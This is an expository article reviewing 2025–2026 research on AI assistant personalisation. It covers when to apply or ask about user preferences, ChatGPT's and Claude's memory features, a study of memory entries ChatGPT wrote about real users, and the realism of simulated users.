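Users don't always prefer personalized answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with notes about the person and the other without. People preferred the answer with notes 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%, and otherwise had no preference. When the prompt encouraged the model to use the notes wherever it could, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had chosen pairs in which the notes made a large difference, so the results don't describe all requests.

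Sometimes a preference applies to only part of an answer. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that assistants with a note that the user prefers short, simple answers left out information the user needed for a decision, without telling them. The user may well want fewer words, but that doesn't mean they want to miss a serious drawback. A choice between "apply" and "suppress" can't express a preference that applies to how an answer is worded but not to which important facts it includes.

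The two possible mistakes also have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a preference applies, *a* the cost of applying it wrongly and *b* the cost of ignoring it wrongly. Applying it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and ignoring it has an expected cost of *pb*, so the assistant should apply the preference when

$$p > \frac{a}{a + b}$$

If a user may have a peanut allergy, leaving peanuts out of a recipe needlessly does little harm, say 1 unit, while including them wrongly could do 100 or more. The assistant should then leave them out if the chance that the allergy matters is above about 1%. For a joke in a letter to the tax office, the harm might be 10 units for including it wrongly and 1 for leaving it out wrongly, so the assistant should include it only if it is more than 91% sure that the joke belongs there.

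Existing models don't seem to adjust for this. Feng, Ma and Chersoni found that even the best model acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall, and that models neglected preferences about health and therapy most. Subtracting the same number from every decision score would make a model less likely to put jokes in official letters, but also less likely to act on an allergy.

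## Asking the user instead of guessing

When an assistant is unsure of a user's preference, it can ask instead of inferring it. For example, it can ask whether a joke belongs in a letter to the tax office, or which flight class to enter in a tool call. A direct answer is usually better evidence than a hint in an old email. But every question takes up the user's time, and someone who wants dinner ideas may not want to answer several questions first.

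### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong guess costs the user 5 units of time and annoyance, and a question costs 1. If the assistant's best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*). The assistant should therefore ask when

$$5\,(1 - p) > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.8$$

In the earlier example, the assistant was 68% sure the user wanted short answers after one "tl;dr?", so it should ask. After two, it was 91% sure and should write a short answer without asking.

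The threshold moves with both costs. The numbers here are invented:

| | Wrong guess | Question | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| Non-refundable ticket | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| User in a hurry | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| Tenth question that day | 5 | 4 | 20% |
| Draft the user can easily correct | 1.5 | 1 | 33% |

The tenth question burdens the user more than the first because all of an assistant's tasks draw on the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes this effect in its model, where searching for a missing detail on one task instead of asking saves the user's attention for the others.

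An assistant can also state its assumption and carry on. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), recommends this where a question would be trivial. An assistant that writes "I've kept this short; tell me if you want more" takes up almost none of the user's time if the guess is right.

People follow the rule only roughly. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 118 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to ask before carrying out an instruction, such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet". Ratings were about 20 points higher with two cabinets than with one, but a third cabinet made no difference. When a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, ratings rose by only about 4 points.

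Language models can apply the rule if a program takes them through it step by step. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) had a model list what the user might want, simulate the answers to a possible question, and estimate how much each answer would improve its next action. The model asked only if the expected improvement outweighed the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, this method satisfied about half of the preferences, about as many as an assistant that always asked, with one-eleventh of the questions. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, where the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, the method relied more on corrections and asked less.

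Ordinary reasoning doesn't seem to achieve this. On the same ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4 mini rarely asked anything when its reasoning effort was set above "low". Models do respond when the prompt tells them how valuable the user's time is. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.9% of its work when it could consult a supervisor and 56% when told that the user was a busy executive, but it gained more from each question it asked the executive.

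### Asking now for later

An assistant can reuse the answer to a question about a standing preference. If the answer will settle ten later requests, a wrong belief does 50 units of harm instead of 5, and the assistant should ask unless it is at least 98% sure. But it is hard to know which preferences will matter later.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, tested AI assistants on 20 invented users who each had about 14 hidden rules, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. An assistant first helped each user with about 28 everyday tasks and could ask questions as it did so. It then had to act while the user was offline, for example by answering an invitation. Eight leading models passed 15–24% of these later tasks, compared with 83–97% when they were given the relevant rule.

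Six of the eight models hardly asked about standing preferences, even when the prompt suggested it. When told to ask one such question in every session, seven complied, but only 6–10% of their questions were about one of the user's rules. That figure understates how useful the questions would be in practice. The simulated user deflected questions about anything else, but a real user could have answered some of them usefully. The simulated users also never hinted at their rules, so the models had nothing to guide their questions. An assistant that heard a user mention eating bread at a fish restaurant would at least know to ask about fish.

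### A hidden preference and a judge

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., October 2025) tested how well assistants choose their questions. A simulated user has one or more hidden preferences, answers truthfully and volunteers nothing. In each turn, the assistant asks one question, then writes a complete answer to the user's original request. A judge that knows the preferences checks each answer, and the conversation ends when one satisfies them all or the turns run out.

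There are three tasks:

- **Twenty Questions.** The assistant has 20 turns to identify an object, such as an animal or a landmark, through yes/no questions. In one version it knows the category.
- **Personalised answers.** The assistant has 10 turns to answer a question about, say, shopping or medical care for a user with one to three hidden preferences.
- **Personalised summaries.** The assistant has 10 turns to summarise a news story, encyclopedia article, physics paper or patent for a user with two or three preferences about the summary.

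The table shows the lowest and highest results across topics and four small models, all now old: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| | Success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, category known | 62–95% | 6.6–13.1 |
| Twenty Questions, category unknown | 7–97% | 8.3–19.7 |
| Answers, one preference | 53–100% | 1.8–6.7 |
| Answers, three preferences | 17–93% | 2.3–9.1 |
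| Summaries, two preferences | 53–93% | 2.7–6.6 |
| Summaries, three preferences | 44–93% | 3.0–7.5 |

The abstract gives a narrower range of 32% to 98%. Much of the variation comes from the topic. With three preferences, every model succeeded on at least 87% of medical questions, but none on more than 50% of shopping questions.

The averages count each failed conversation as using every turn, so they make successful questioning look slower than it was. Qwen, for example, succeeded on 17% of shopping requests with three preferences and averaged 9.07 turns. If the other 83% count as 10 turns each, the successful conversations took *x* turns on average, where

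$$0.83 \times 10 + 0.17x = 9.07, \qquad x \approx 4.5$$

An assistant that hasn't found a user's preferences by the middle of the conversation seems unlikely to find them later. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) found that the benefit of questions levelled off after three to five turns. The 21 models it tested asked only 1.42 questions on average when allowed five turns, and in 29% of cases their personalised answers suited the user less well than generic ones.

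An assistant's questions can narrow a conversation before it has covered the basics. In one example, a user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asks about cuisine, then about price and formality, and asks about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen asks about cuisine, Indian regions, dishes from one region and festivals before asking about diet in its fifth. Each of Qwen's questions follows naturally from the user's last answer.

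An assistant can find a preference and still fail to follow it. The most common errors were forgetting the preference later in the conversation and applying it only partly. The test is also easier than real use because there is no penalty for asking questions and the judge decides when to stop, whereas a real assistant has to decide for itself when it knows enough. The judge followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations, according to a review by three Claude models.

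### Noticing that there is something to ask

The assistants in that test were told to ask questions. In ordinary use, an assistant must first notice that it needs to ask, which may be hardest when it appears to know the user well. *Beyond Static Profiles* gives each invented user five stable preferences that hold in every setting and five situational ones that reverse depending on the setting. Past dialogues show, for example, that one user makes quick, simple meals for two but elaborate dinners for guests. That user then says, "I need to plan a meal for tonight. What should I make?" without mentioning whether guests are coming.

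The two habits support opposite recommendations, so the best response is to ask who is coming to dinner. DeepSeek V3.2 instead assumed, without saying so, that there would be no guests, and recommended pasta with garlic, saying the evening called for "simple fuel over elaborate art".

The table shows how five models handled such requests when they saw only the relevant dialogues. An answer fails if it breaks a preference or is irrelevant.

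| | Asked | Stated an assumption | Chose silently | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 12.1% | 10.7% | 68.6% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.8% | 8.9% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 1.5% | 6.2% | 72.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 1.3% | 3.5% | 80.4% | 14.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.4% | 0.7% | 87.1% | 11.8% |

Adding the user's other situational habits to the history made GLM-4.6 less likely to identify gaps in its information, and it asked the user only 6.9% of the time.

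The scoring always ranks asking a question above stating an assumption, but the cost rule doesn't support this. The user may need only one more message to correct a wrong dinner suggestion, so saying "assuming it's just the two of you" could work as well as asking. But the models rarely stated their assumptions either.

The exact shares are uncertain because GLM-4.6 generated the data, graded the answers, and also ranked first. Another grader's scores were within one point of the GLM-4.6 scores 93% of the time, but one point separates choosing silently from stating an assumption.

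Sometimes the request itself shows whether a known habit applies, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. Another user plays basketball every week but prefers quiet historic sites when tired. After a hard week, the user says they are "wiped out" and asks how to answer colleagues who want to play on Saturday. DeepSeek says to go, since a tough week is "just extra fuel". On requests that made the setting clear, GLM-4.6 was again the best of the five models, but only 31% of its answers scored at least 4.5 out of 5.

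### When the user has no answer yet

Asking works only if the user can answer. Someone buying their first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, so they can't say how much they want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, June 2026) argues that people form many of their preferences while choosing, so an assistant should help them form those preferences instead of only asking. Clothes buyers can usually name a price limit at once, but they may need examples to choose a neckline and an explanation to choose between viscose and lyocell.

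In one experiment, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features. For each feature, they could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation. They differed in which features they needed help with.

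Any reply that wasn't blank counted as a preference, so the experiment shows that people can answer when given help, but not that they would give the same answer next week or be happier with the sweater.

A larger test, CoShop, used simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. The assistant could talk with the shopper for up to five turns before recommending five items. The shopper then chose one, judging only by the features they had learned to care about. None of the five models led shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time in any category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to draw them out. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with those who sometimes needed examples or explanations. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm what they had already said.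 The typical conversation with any of the models contained no explanations.

These results show that questions aloften fail, but they can't show that there was no preference to find, because each simulated shopper's preferences all come from a target item taken from a real person's purchases or ratings. If people construct preferences as they choose, showing the same person different examples could lead them to a different sweater, and an assistant that picks the examples would partly decide what the user wants.

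Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, assume instead that users have a general direction that becomes specific as they see options. A user who wants a "unique tone" for an essay may not know what tone they mean until they read a draft and find it too emotional. The researchers trained models to offer drafts and alternatives in such cases, then tested one in a study where 75 people each wrote with one of three models. With the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model, a difference of one person in groups of about 25. The more informative result is that only four of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal of preference, though a 15-minute writing task leaves little time for one.

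The rule for when to ask can allow for users who don't know what they want. If only half of users can give a useful answer, a question prevents only half of the wrong guesses, and the confidence threshold below which the assistant should ask falls from 80% to 60%. If fewer than one in five can answer usefully, asking is never worthwhile with the same weights for questions and wrong guesses, and the assistant should show options instead.

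The argument from constructed preferences is strong for unfamiliar purchases. It is also a reason not to save "likes deep lugs" as a standing preference after one conversation about boots, since the user may have formed that view only from the examples the assistant showed.

Guessing is much harder to justify for diet than for preferences that users can't easily describe. Someone with a gluten intolerance usually knows about it before asking for restaurants in Rome, and can say so in a word if asked. Answer length is a less clear case, because a new user may not yet know what they dislike. After a hundred replies they probably do, but by then their chat history may already contain complaints that reveal the preference.

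## ChatGPT's memory: inference in a product in daily use

ChatGPT has a memory so that users don't have to repeat their standing preferences in every conversation. OpenAI first presented it as a notebook that users could ask ChatGPT to write in. By 2026, it had become a profile that ChatGPT writes in the background from whatever users talk about.

### From saved notes to "dreaming"

The first version, launched in April 2024, kept a list of short notes called saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces the latest version, describes that list's weaknesses. ChatGPT wrote notes only during a conversation, and it relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". It forgot whatever it hadn't written down, and old notes went out of date.

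On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT also began to use past conversations. According to *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, it could draw on details it had never saved as memories. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out at the time that OpenAI hadn't clearly explained how the two kinds of memory worked together.

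OpenAI now says that the 2025 change introduced "dreaming", a background process that reads many of a user's conversations and combines what it finds into one account of the user. Dreaming can pick up details that nobody asked ChatGPT to remember. At first it only supplemented the saved memories. The new version, which Bonifacic (2026) reported on June 4 in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, can work without them. It produces a prose profile, with sections such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of facts (The Decoder, *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*).

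The process also revises the profile as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", so a user who is back in California and wants take-out no longer gets suggestions for restaurants in Singapore. Trips are easier to update than preferences, which usually have no end date. Some of VitaBench 2.0's invented users, for instance, quietly drop a diet when a pregnancy ends. OpenAI doesn't explain how dreaming handles such changes.

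### OpenAI's accuracy figures

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows their preferences and accounts for the passage of time. The table combines percentages from The Decoder and from Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. Neither outlet gives a 2024 figure for the passage of time.

| | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and early dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
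|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

ChatGPT scores lowest on preferences in 2026, still failing to follow them in more than a quarter of the tests. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same language model wrote the answers in all three years, so some of the improvement may come from better models rather than better memory.

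The 71.3% is also weak evidence about inference from implicit cues. OpenAI counts "implicit preferences" among those that ChatGPT should follow, but its example is a user who says "I live near San Francisco" and should therefore get local suggestions. That user has stated the relevant fact outright, and nearly everyone who lives near San Francisco would want restaurants nearby, so a population prior is enough to infer the preference. The line about bread in the team lunch email is a much harder cue. All of OpenAI's examples also reward ChatGPT for using what it remembers, and none tests for over-personalisation.

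### What users can see and change

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and type corrections into it. They can also return to the older list of saved memories where available. A "Sources" button below some answers shows which chats, notes or emails contributed.

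The summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and the sources may not include everything that shaped an answer.

Removing something can take several steps, because ChatGPT may hold the same information in more than one place:

| What the user does | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less often | The chat, file or email it came from |
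| Deletes a chat | The chat disappears | Any saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise answers | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary disappears and memory stops | Past chats, which ChatGPT may use again if the user turns memory back on |

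Anthropic has moved Claude in nearly the opposite direction. Claude used to summarise a user's conversations every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It now saves separate topics during the conversation, each as a short file that the user can read, edit or delete. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates this change to August 25. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religion. Users can switch these on, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves one. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses a gluten allergy as its example, so with the default settings Claude's memory would omit the kind of restriction that the user in PrefEval has. The Decoder reports that Google's Gemini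 has been able to recall past chats since February 2025, two months before ChatGPT could.

### 2,050 notes about real people

Almost all the experiments so far used invented users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had written about real users.

The entries come from ChatGPT histories that Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected for *Bowling with ChatGPT* between July 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants requested their histories from OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. They then donated the histories to the researchers, who paid $5 for the conversations.

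Dash and colleagues used data from 80 of these people. The histories record each time ChatGPT called "bio", the internal tool that writes saved memories, so the researchers could match every entry with the user message just before it. Fifteen people had no entries, and the other 65 had about 32 each.

The study therefore covers only saved memories, the oldest part of the system, and not what dreaming inferred from past chats. OpenAI released the new version months after data collection ended.

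To identify which memory entries users had asked for, the researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". They found that 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message containing such a request, and they attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT acting on its own. The exact share is uncertain because the search terms they list are all English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. But even if there were several times as many requests, most entries would still be unprompted, which fits poorly with OpenAI's description of a system that waited for strong cues.

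When ChatGPT saves a note without being asked, it may be recording a preference the user stated rather than one it inferred, and it may tell the user that it has done so. In one example, a user writes "I prefer work life balance", and ChatGPT saves that preference and displays the words "Updated saved memory".

GPT-4o, working from the GDPR's definitions, found personal data in 28% of memory entries. In 7%, it found data from the special categories that the law protects more strictly, most often about health. These shares are rough, because two of the researchers checked 100 entries and agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. The coding was also narrower than the law. It looked for details such as names, addresses and aspects of a person's identity, while the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which arguably includes everything in a named user's memory.

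OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. Yet 35% of the users with memory entries had at least one about their health.

**Psychological information.** GPT-4o also classified 52% of entries as describing a mental state, such as an emotion, belief or desire. Of these, 73% record desires, which here include preferences and goals. That is about 38% of all entries (0.52 × 0.73), and most standing preferences would be among them. Because a plain preference counts as a desire, the psychological entries are usually less intrusive than they can sound, but some are very personal, such as one about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

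### What "grounded" means

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded" in what users said. To get this figure, they calculated the share of each memory's words that also appeared in the user's history, then averaged those shares. The remaining 16% is therefore the average share of words that didn't appear in the history, not the share of memories that ChatGPT made up or inferred.

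One of their examples shows why matching words is a weak test. A user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Only one of the entry's three words, "Nirvana", is in the message, so the match is 33%. But the full history also includes earlier memory entries. If one of those were "User likes hiking", all three words would match, for a score of 100%, even though the user still hadn't said whether they like Nirvana.

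The average match was 47% when the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, and 63% when they added the user's earlier messages in the same conversation. Part of the rise to 84% must come from having more text to match.

For a second measure, more directly relevant to the question, GPT-4o read each entry alongside the user's history and rated how well the history supported it. Its ratings agreed with those of two human annotators in about 94% of cases on a sample of 50.

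| GPT-4o's rating | Share of entries | What the user asked for | What ChatGPT saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | Questions to ask an employer at a job interview | The user is preparing for a job interview |
| Logically inferred | 14% | Cheap meals that give more energy | The user wants more energy through a better diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | Bands like Nirvana | The user likes Nirvana |
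| Unsupported | 4% | A cover letter, with a file attached | The user's name |

The name in the last example was probably in the attached file, which GPT-4o couldn't see when it rated the entry, so this isn't really an error. ChatGPT therefore seems to have invented very little, and most of its notes repeat what users told it. The inferred and weakly supported entries come to about 390, or six per user with a memory.

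Those six entries matter most here because they show ChatGPT inferring a preference from a request. The Nirvana entry may well be right, but the user could have been making a playlist for somebody else. Even a well-supported entry may not describe a lasting preference, as with the job interview, which will soon be over.

The study can't show how many preferences ChatGPT missed. In CUPID's terms, it measures something like precision but not recall. If a user hinted in an email that they don't eat fish and ChatGPT saved nothing, the study would have no entry to examine. A memory system that recorded only explicit statements would score very well on this measure but fail most of the tests of implicit cues.

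### What 80 volunteers can show

The donated histories are good evidence of what ChatGPT does in ordinary use because most of the conversations took place before anyone asked for them. As Karnam and colleagues point out, people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. The histories show that ChatGPT saved health information and usually didn't wait for an instruction.

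They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens to users in general. All 80 participants had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, nearly all lived in the United States or Europe, and 58 were men. People with the most sensitive histories may also have been the least willing to share them, which would make the health figure too low.

The number of people also limits precision. The 35% with health information in memory is about 23 people out of 65. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be

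$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{65}} \approx 0.12$$

so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 47%. Having 2,050 entries doesn't help much with this, because entries about the same person tend to resemble one another.

### Inferring without telling the user

The case for silent inference is that it saves people from repeating themselves and accounts for preferences they wouldn't think to mention. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help planning an itinerary for a few free days in Singapore. ChatGPT remembers that they dislike cramped seating when they eat alone, and suggests restaurants that take reservations instead of the city's crowded food halls.

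The case against inferring preferences is that users can't correct an inference they don't know about. Suppose a teacher twice asks ChatGPT for cheap hotels for a school trip, and it concludes that the teacher has little money. When the teacher next asks for a hotel, for a wedding anniversary, it lists only cheap ones. The teacher never sees the hotels it left out, so nothing looks wrong. If the teacher picks one of the cheap hotels, that choice looks like further evidence of a small budget. Dash and colleagues suspect that earlier memories influence later ones, though their only evidence is the increase in matching words.

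In the Singapore example, ChatGPT explains why it is avoiding the food halls, so the user can object if the reason is wrong. Doing this with every inference would make answers tedious, and RPEval counts repeated mentions of a preference as an error. A memory that labeled each guess and linked it to the message it came from would let users check the guesses without cluttering the answers. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for keeping what the user said separate from what the model guessed, but the company's help page doesn't mention such a label in the memory summary. "Don't mention this again" could make a wrong inference harder to notice if ChatGPT stopped mentioning it but kept acting on it.

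Anthropic notifies users when Claude saves a memory entry, but only for sensitive topics. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports an objection from the journalist David Gewirtz that someone who is struggling and wants help may not be reassured by a warning every time they discuss the problem.

### Rewording the message first

Dash and colleagues propose a tool, Attribution Shield, that acts before ChatGPT saves anything. It predicts what memory a message would produce, warns the user if it contains personal data, and suggests a more general wording. For example, it rewords "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

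The tool runs on open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, which learned to imitate ChatGPT's notes from only five users' examples. Two of the researchers rated about 80% of the best model's predictions as very similar to the real entries. On 36 test messages, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the reworded versions more private, and the researchers found that about nine in ten still led to a useful answer.

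That test measured only the immediate answer. The rewording removes the cue, so ChatGPT would also have nothing to use next time, and a user who follows every suggestion will have to keep repeating themselves. Attribution Shield is useful for keeping a subject out of a profile, but it can't correct a wrong inference already there.

Hiding a user's profile doesn't fully protect it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that an outsider who deals with a user's assistant can partly infer, from the assistant's choices, what it has retained about that user. The stronger safeguards they tested reduced this leakage but also made the assistant less useful to its owner.

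## Whether synthetic histories measure the right thing

Apart from the notes that ChatGPT wrote about real users, most of the evidence so far comes from synthetic histories, which may not reflect real use for three reasons. A model may score well by guessing a user's preferences from the kind of person they seem to be. Invented users may not talk as real ones do. A hint written by a language model may also be easy or hard to interpret for reasons that don't apply to hints from people.

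### Preferences that no stereotype predicts

Guessing clearly affects some tests. In PersonaMem-v2, models did 16 points better on preferences that fit a stereotype than on those that went against one. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) try to make such guesses useless by assigning style preferences at random in their test, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (*APM*).

Each invented user writes in a recognisable way, such as enthusiastically or drily. Answers differ along ten "principles", such as how persuasive they are. Before each run, a program draws a random table *C* that links the users' traits to the principles. A user with traits *a* then has the preferences

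$$p = C\,a$$

Take a small version with two traits (enthusiastic, formal) and two principles (persuasive, elaborate), and suppose the program draws

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An enthusiastic user has *a* = (1, 0), so *p* = (1, 0) and the user wants persuasive answers. A dry user has *a* = (−1, 0) and wants the opposite. A formal user has *a* = (0, 1) and wants answers that are not elaborate. In the next run, enthusiastic users may want something else, so knowing what such people usually like doesn't help a model.

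The user's history is two ordinary prompts that a language model has rewritten in the user's style. Nobody could tell from these alone that an enthusiastic person wants persuasion. The systems learn the link from 4,000 training users, whose simulated reactions are used to score any answer, and are then tested on 1,000 new users for whom they have only the histories. APM therefore removes the influence of the stereotypes a model already has, but the system has to learn a new one. It measures how well a system recognises a style and applies what it has learned about people who write that way. The line about eating bread at the fish restaurant is a different kind of evidence, because the preference led the user to write it.

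### Cancelling the judge's bias

Model judges tend to confuse personalisation with general quality. Spohn and colleagues told Qwen3.5-27B to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge of personalisation scored its answers 1.78, compared with 0.81 for ordinary ones.

In APM, the judge instead rates an answer *y* on one principle at a time. The reward multiplies each rating *J<sub>j</sub>* by the user's preference on that principle:

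$$r = \sum_j p_j\,J_j(y)$$

Suppose the judge overrates a model's usual answers and gives them 8 for persuasiveness. They earn +8 from a user who wants persuasion and −8 from one who doesn't. Since the signs in *C* are random, the average is zero. Spohn and colleagues prove that this holds for any judge if the model ignores the history. The table is then independent of both the user's traits and the answer, so each term splits in two:

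$$E[C_{ji}\,a_i\,J_j] = E[C_{ji}]\;E[a_i\,J_j] = 0$$

They compared three ways of using a history:

- **Retrieval** finds the three training users with the most similar histories and shows the model which answers they liked and disliked, either as examples or in summary.
- **Prompt optimisation** turns the history into a string of numbers that goes in front of the request, and trains the model to use it.
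- **Routing** has a small classifier read the history and pick one principle and a direction, which becomes a plain instruction such as "be persuasive".

The table shows how many users got a better answer with personalisation for each user who got a worse one. A ratio of 1 means no benefit.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Prompt optimisation | 1.00 | – |
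| Retrieval, examples | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval, summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing, given the true preference | 1.64 | 2.88 |

A ratio of 1.79 means that the personalised answer won 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Even with the true preference it won only 74%, partly because the style of an answer to a short factual question can't vary much. With four prompts in the history instead of two, routing reached a ratio of 2.21, or 69%. Retrieval did badly at least partly because it tended to find users who had asked about the same topics rather than users who wrote in the same way.

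Systems can adapt to a user when no existing stereotype helps them, but the best method here is well short of what it could do with the right preference. APM is also stricter than real life, where some general knowledge about people is true and useful. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes that knowledge part of the test. A model has to work out a user's personality from conversations about work and hobbies, then suggest a way of coping with distress that psychologists have linked to that personality, so it needs a good population prior. But every invented user follows the pattern, so the test can't show how a model would treat someone who doesn't.

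### Do invented users talk like real ones?

Most researchers simulate a user by telling an assistant model to play one. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, argue that such models make poor users because their training taught them to be clear, thorough and agreeable. They instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Given a rough goal and the conversation so far, it learned to predict what the user wrote next. They compared it with GPT-4o playing a user:

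| | Real users | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 94.0% | 74.4% | 94.6% |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 1.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| Human-written, according to an AI detector | 90% | 3% | 80% |
| Stays in the role of user | – | 39% | 94% |
| Keeps to the goal when the assistant suggests another | – | 71% | 95% |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did (F1) | – | 1.4 | 63.5 |

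The assistant's score depended on which model simulated the user. On coding and mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. However, UserLM-8b added demands that weren't in the original task far more often (43.8% against 1.1%), so some of the problems may have become harder.

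*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) helps to settle this by comparing 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same 165 customer service tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, because the simulators were too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. A simulated customer would open with a full name, email address and order number, where a real one might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah".

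UserLM-8b did poorly here, scoring 62.0 on a 0-to-100 scale of likeness to people. The best simulator scored 76.0, and people scored 92.7 when compared with other people. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The assistant succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulator's trouble following a complicated role. A simulator that makes an assistant fail more often is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

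Testers also cannot correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in four countries. Simulation made the assistant look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English.

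### More talk, more cues

How much users reveal about themselves matters most for tests of preferences. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, had seven simulators redo 1,000 real conversations. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while assistant models playing a character suited to the task wrote between 412 and 2,102. Many preference tests create their users in a similar way. Simulated users also tended to give more praise and to mention more of their relationships, past actions and plans. Each such detail is a possible cue, so a synthetic history may contain more cues than a real one.

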